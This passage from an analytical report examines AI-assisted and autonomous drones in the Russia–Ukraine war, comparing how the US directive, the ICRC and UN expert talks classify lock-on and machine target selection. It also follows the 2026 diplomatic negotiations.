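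Experts also described the same drone differently. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, said that machines were "making decisions to strike" and compared the future to a *Terminator* film. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called it "a preprogrammed tool" that had learned in virtual reality to track specific objects. The evidence is compatible with both descriptions, because the software could choose between objects at the gas station, but people had chosen the station and the kinds of object to look for.

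Retellings soon left out this distinction. Operators selected the gas station, and the drone failed to reach it. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) does not mention that people chose the target. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, states that the drone "independently selected and struck a gas station".

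Bondar told The New York Times that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Her April report had mentioned "resulting civilian casualties" from the V2U, but those may have been injuries rather than deaths, or she may have considered the earlier evidence too weak to count as documentation.

### How common machine selection is

Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* draws on interviews with more than a dozen developers, drone makers, military insiders and analysts in spring 2026. It concludes that no weapon yet combined navigation, detection, target selection and attack without a pilot. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War said that Russian operators still had to determine the target and that "the automatic decision-making component is still missing".

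At about the same time, Bondar concluded that Russia had probably fielded such a weapon. The accounts differ partly because Bondar was asking whether any such drone had flown in combat, while several of the interviewees were talking about weapons that work reliably in large numbers. One of them, a drone developer with the call sign Walrus, said that both sides already had the capability but did not use it widely. Since then, the evidence from Zaporizhzhia has made it hard to claim flatly that no such weapon exists.

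Reports from the autumn do not show that drones now routinely choose their own targets. *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), from the Ukrainian news agency УНН, stated in September that the technology could not yet fully replace the operator. Internetua's *ШІ змінює сучасну війну та прискорює роботу дронів* (2026), summarising the Financial Times, describes Ukrainian drones that can recognise dozens of categories of military object. Operators set parameters before launch, and the software then "helps" to detect and classify targets. Ukraine said that strikes using AI had increased tenfold in 2026. This figure does not show how often software chose the target, because we do not know how many of those strikes used only lock-on.

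In October, Radio Svoboda ran a more dramatic headline, *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* (2026), which means "Found it, hit it. Now without the operator". In the accompanying quotation, the speaker praises AI for seeing a target from a kilometre away, even when the user can't, and marking it with a little square. The square could be a suggestion for the operator to approve, so it is unclear whether the drone chooses its own targets. In November, Molfar itself confirmed that Russia uses weapons that lock on automatically and keep going after losing their link, but it attributed the claim that some also choose targets to Ukrainian intelligence.

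### Recognition errors

Software that chooses targets can overlook them. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots spotted, even though the developers had plenty of footage of Russian tanks to train on. A programmer with the National Guard said that detection becomes unreliable when the target is only a few pixels wide. Snow can also cause errors if the training footage included too little of it. Stepanenko said that after Ukraine's drone attack on Russian air bases, Russia repainted its aircraft and put tyres on them to make them harder to recognise.

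Some companies report better results. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, said its software identifies Russian targets with more than 80 percent certainty. In his demonstration, that figure was the confidence score shown next to each vehicle, and it was lower for vehicles further away. A confidence score is the software's own estimate, so it can be high even when the label is wrong. Measuring the error rate requires comparing the labels with what the objects really were.

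The share of targets that are mistakes also depends on where the drone searches. Suppose software correctly flags 80 percent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 5 percent of civilian ones. If half of 1,000 vehicles near the front are military, it flags 400 military vehicles and 25 civilian ones, so about 6 percent of its targets are mistakes. On a road far behind the front where only 20 of 1,000 vehicles are military, the same software flags 16 military vehicles and 49 civilian ones, so about three quarters of its targets are mistakes.

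Molfar argues that even a 25 percent error rate would not matter much to an army with enough cheap drones. That may be true militarily, since another drone can attack a target the first one missed, but Molfar does not account for whatever the first drone hit instead.

People are harder to classify than vehicles. Bondar noted that software still cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians, and Ukrainian soldiers have worried about autonomous drones attacking their own side. Training a drone to look for propane tanks avoids the need to classify people but does not protect those near the tanks. The Kyiv Independent considered it out of the question that Ukraine would soon let its long-range drones choose targets, because they spend so much time over Russian cities and civilians. Fedorov's account of the Crimea tests suggests that Ukraine has been more willing to try this over occupied territory.

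## What weapons law and the UN talks make of lock-on

No treaty defines an autonomous weapon, so whether lock-on counts as one depends on which working definition people use. Three important definitions, from US military policy, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and a UN expert group, all exclude the simplest lock-on strike, in which a pilot marks one tank and the drone flies into it. It is less clear whether they exclude strikes in which software helps to find the target or can pick one from a group.

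### Three definitions

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". It may use software to find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator or steer toward a selected one, as long as the operator decides what to attack.

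The semi-autonomous category also includes fire-and-forget missiles, which need no outside guidance after launch, and lock-on-after-launch munitions, whose seekers find the target only in flight. Crews using either rely on tactics and procedures to maximize the chance that the seeker detects only the target they selected.

These definitions may soon change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline passed on September 3, apparently without a published revision. A week after the memorandum, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid update, including less testing and less room for human judgement.

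The ICRC, which promotes the laws of war, has since 2021 defined autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. A person activates the weapon, and it strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a "target profile", a general description such as the shape and heat of a tank. The person therefore doesn't know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where. *Target profiles* (Moyes, 2020), a paper for the campaign group Article 36, likewise describes a process in which sensor data is analysed and force is applied without human engagement.

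The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. The expert group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one able to "identify, select, and engage a target" and to carry out these tasks "without intervention by a human operator". By June 2026, the phrase about intervention had become "without intervention by a human operating the system", as quoted in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026).

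Hours before the group adopted its final report in September, its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained how the group understood the latest wording, according to a machine-generated United Nations transcript. The test was now whether a system "is capable of" these functions, whatever its designers built it for. A system still counts if people choose only a category of targets and leave it to find the objects, but not if they have chosen the target or a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation.

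### Applying them to three drones

| Case | US directive | ICRC | CCW expert group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pilot marks one tank | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Software highlights vehicles and a pilot approves one | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Probably not autonomous, but unclear if the drone can also attack without approval |
| A drone searches an area and hits any tank it finds | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |

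The definitions agree about the marked tank because the pilot has selected it. The expert group's text joins its three verbs with "and", so lock-on, which automates only the engagement, does not meet the definition. The group debated using "or" instead, which would have covered lock-on and every homing missile.

The classification of a drone that highlights vehicles and waits for approval can depend on whether the test is what the weapon is meant to do or what it can do. The US definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what it is "intended" to attack. If the drone also has a mode in which it attacks without approval, the Pentagon treats it as autonomous for the purpose of review. If it has no such mode, but a technician could add one by changing a few lines of code, it would still be semi-autonomous in the US, whereas a state could argue at the UN that it is already "capable of" choosing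 targets. The chair's explanation doesn't settle whether a capability that needs new code counts.

All three definitions cover a drone that searches for any tank. Under the US directive, a particular model of tank is a type of target, not a specific group. The ICRC's definition treats the tank's description as a target profile.

The definitions may lead to different classifications if a surveillance drone spots five tanks in a column and the pilot sends an attack drone to hit any of them. The attack drone is semi-autonomous under the US directive, which gives "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as an example of a specific target group. The CCW chair's explanation also excludes it from autonomous weapons. It probably counts as autonomous under the ICRC's definition, because its sensors and a target profile determine which tank it hits.

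The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another machine-made transcript, records states arguing about this at the expert group's last session. Bangladesh wanted to replace "specific group of targets" with "group of specific targets". It feared that the first phrase would let a system pick individual targets within a broader category, while the second would make clear that a person had chosen each one. Panama and Colombia also supported this wording and credited it to the ICRC. The chair kept "specific group of targets" but ruled out the broader reading in his explanation.

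This could even affect how the gas station attack in Zaporizhzhia is classified. If the Russian operators chose the propane tanks at that station as a group, the drone might be semi-autonomous under the US directive, although its software picked the tank. If they chose only the station and loaded a general description of propane tanks, the drone looks autonomous. The published evidence doesn't show which they did.

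### Lock-on and older missiles

Weapons that fly themselves to a target chosen by a person are much older than FPV drones. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, traces them to the Second World War, when the US Navy used the radar-guided Bat glide bomb against ships. The heat-seeking AIM-9 air-to-air missile followed in 1958. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, classes fire-and-forget missiles as semi-autonomous, or "human in the loop", because they use autonomous functions to attack targets people have identified.

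A locked-on FPV drone fits that category better than some of the missiles do. The crew of a lock-on-after-launch missile has to trust the seeker to find the right object. An FPV pilot marks the object after launch, and so chooses it later and often from closer up.

However, an FPV drone takes 72 seconds to cover 2,000 metres, while a missile at twice the speed of sound takes about three. A drone whose software searches again for a lost target may also hit a different vehicle. Under the US directive, that hit would be an "unintended engagement" by a semi-autonomous weapon. Under the UN text, a state could argue that software able to switch to a new vehicle is capable of selecting one.

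The law of armed conflict requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Aurel Sari, a law professor at the University of Exeter, divides this duty into four parts in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). The attacker has to gather information, judge how reliable it is, decide whether the object is a lawful target, and confirm that this object is the one about to be hit. If a person selects the target in advance, people can do all four before they send the weapon.

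That is impossible with the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area, compares radar signals with a stored library and dives on a match. People decide beforehand that enemy air-defence radars are lawful targets, but the Harpy itself identifies a particular signal as coming from one. It resembles the drone hunting for any tank, and it is already in service. Some older weapons therefore select targets, so a treaty covering only such weapons would still affect existing arsenals.

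Sari uses this to criticise the ICRC, which holds that people must judge the lawfulness of every possible strike when they activate an autonomous weapon. He argues that nobody can check a specific target the weapon hasn't found yet, so on a strict reading no autonomous weapon could be lawful, which is not the ICRC's view. The ICRC would limit the types of target, the area and the duration so tightly that a person can make the judgement in advance. This is more plausible for tanks in an empty field than for vehicles on a busy road. With lock-on the problem hardly arises, because the pilot can check the actual target before marking it.

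### What depends on the label

In the United States, the label mostly determines who has to approve a weapon. Three senior officials must generally sign off on an autonomous weapon before development and again before it enters service, although the deputy secretary can waive this in urgent cases. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need that review. The directive doesn't cover munitions that an operator guides by hand, including wire-guided ones, so it probably doesn't cover a fiber-optic FPV drone without added software either.

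A treaty could have much larger consequences. ICRC (2026), a working paper for the September session, recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the others to "military objectives by nature", things that are inherently military, such as tanks. Under such a treaty, if lock-on counted as autonomous, a pilot could no longer lock onto a soldier but could still fly the drone into the same soldier by hand. Lipa and Bober could not have locked onto the warehouses at Borysivka either, because a warehouse becomes a military target only through how soldiers use it.

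Supporters of a broad definition can reply that it doesn't require a broad ban. Germany told the expert group that the characterisation should be broad, and states could prohibit some weapons it covers while only regulating others. This would work if they wrote separate rules for lock-on, because the two rules the ICRC proposes make sense for a weapon that matches objects to a profile, but much less for one whose pilot has already chosen the object.

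Calling every drone with lock-on a killer robot can also make regulation look hopeless, because armies already have tens of thousands of these drones and a ban seems to come too late. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, argues that autonomous weapons are "now being deployed to the battlefield, for example in Ukraine", but that states still have time to restrict them. States have banned other weapons long after armies began using them, as they did with anti-personnel mines in 1997.

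The campaign chose weak evidence, though. Its briefing links to the New York Times magazine article that opens with the lock-on strike at Borysivka. The antenna-less Molniya in Zaporizhzhia would have been a much better example.

Calling every lock-on strike human-controlled is also a problem, because even a pilot who has one second to mark a blurry shape has selected a target under all three definitions. Campaigners want "meaningful human control", which roughly means that people must understand and influence what a weapon does, rather than merely press the button. Stop Killer Robots worries that the talks now focus so much on compliance with existing law that this broader idea is losing influence.

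Under the December draft of the UN text, states should ensure that autonomous weapons can be deactivated in time or can neutralise themselves. The draft does not cover lock-on, so this safeguard could apply to a drone that hunts for tanks but not to one already locked onto a tank. Yet the pilot of a locked-on drone may be unable to stop it once the link fails.

Nobody can recall an artillery shell either, and the law already requires precautions in every attack, whatever the weapon. The US directive goes further by requiring even semi-autonomous weapons to allow appropriate human judgement. If they can't complete an attack within the time and area the operator intended, they must break it off or get more input from the operator. A drone without a link can't receive that input, so it would have to break off. These are good answers to the claim that lock-on escapes regulation, but they depend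 on someone examining what the pilot could see and how long the drone flew after lock-on.

Ireland, agreeing with Brazil and Pakistan, called the exclusion for chosen targets a "loophole", because an operator's assessment becomes less reliable the longer a system operates and the further it travels. Brazil proposed tying the exclusion to the moment and circumstances of the attack. New Zealand was willing to keep the exclusion if states read it narrowly and didn't treat it as an exemption from other safeguards.

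In a separate United Nations transcript, another delegation objected that the important question is who determines the target, not the precise moment. It argued that once a person has chosen the specific target, the critical judgement is complete. This is convincing for a drone that hits a parked tank five seconds after the lock, but less convincing for one that follows a truck for two minutes into a village, even though a person chose that target too.

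### From the September text to the November conference

The expert group's consensus was unusual after a decade of talks. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP story, reported that 128 countries had agreed and called the text a first step toward talks on a possible treaty. The text itself does not create a ban. Turkey stated for the record that it accepted the text only on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations and did not require constant human control in every phase of a weapon's use.

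By August, according to Stop Killer Robots, 130 countries supported a legally binding instrument. More than 70, including 66 members of the CCW, were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. The campaign wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It said a majority of the CCW's members, or 65, could convene a negotiating conference without consensus.

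Russia set out its position the week after the group adopted the text, at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It saw no "convincing arguments" for new restrictions or prohibitions and said that autonomous weapons had big advantages. It accepted that human control was important but wanted each state to decide its form, and wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion. Austria replied that another mandate merely to deliberate would solve nothing. Britain and China welcomed the text and supported a new mandate based on consensus.

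The United States has a national policy that allows autonomous weapons after review. According to South Korea, it proposed changes to the wording of the characterisation in the September debate, including replacing "human" with "human being". Ukraine has a stake in which weapons the characterisation covers, since its pilots rely on lock-on and, by Fedorov's account, it has tested a drone that chooses its own targets.

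In September, states debated whether to exclude "fire-and-forget" systems, using an older name for lock-on. Germany, Ireland, New Zealand and Bangladesh addressed the exclusion without mentioning Ukraine's drones. Russia, Britain, Austria and China didn't mention the drones either when they commented on the report the following week.

The Review Conference, which meets every few years to decide on the treaty's future, took place in Geneva from November 16 to 21. Most states wanted a mandate to negotiate, but Russia objected to the word "negotiate". The conference instead agreed on a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with 2028 as the target date. States can therefore draft a text, but an "instrument" need not be legally binding, and any member, including Russia, can block it under the consensus rule.
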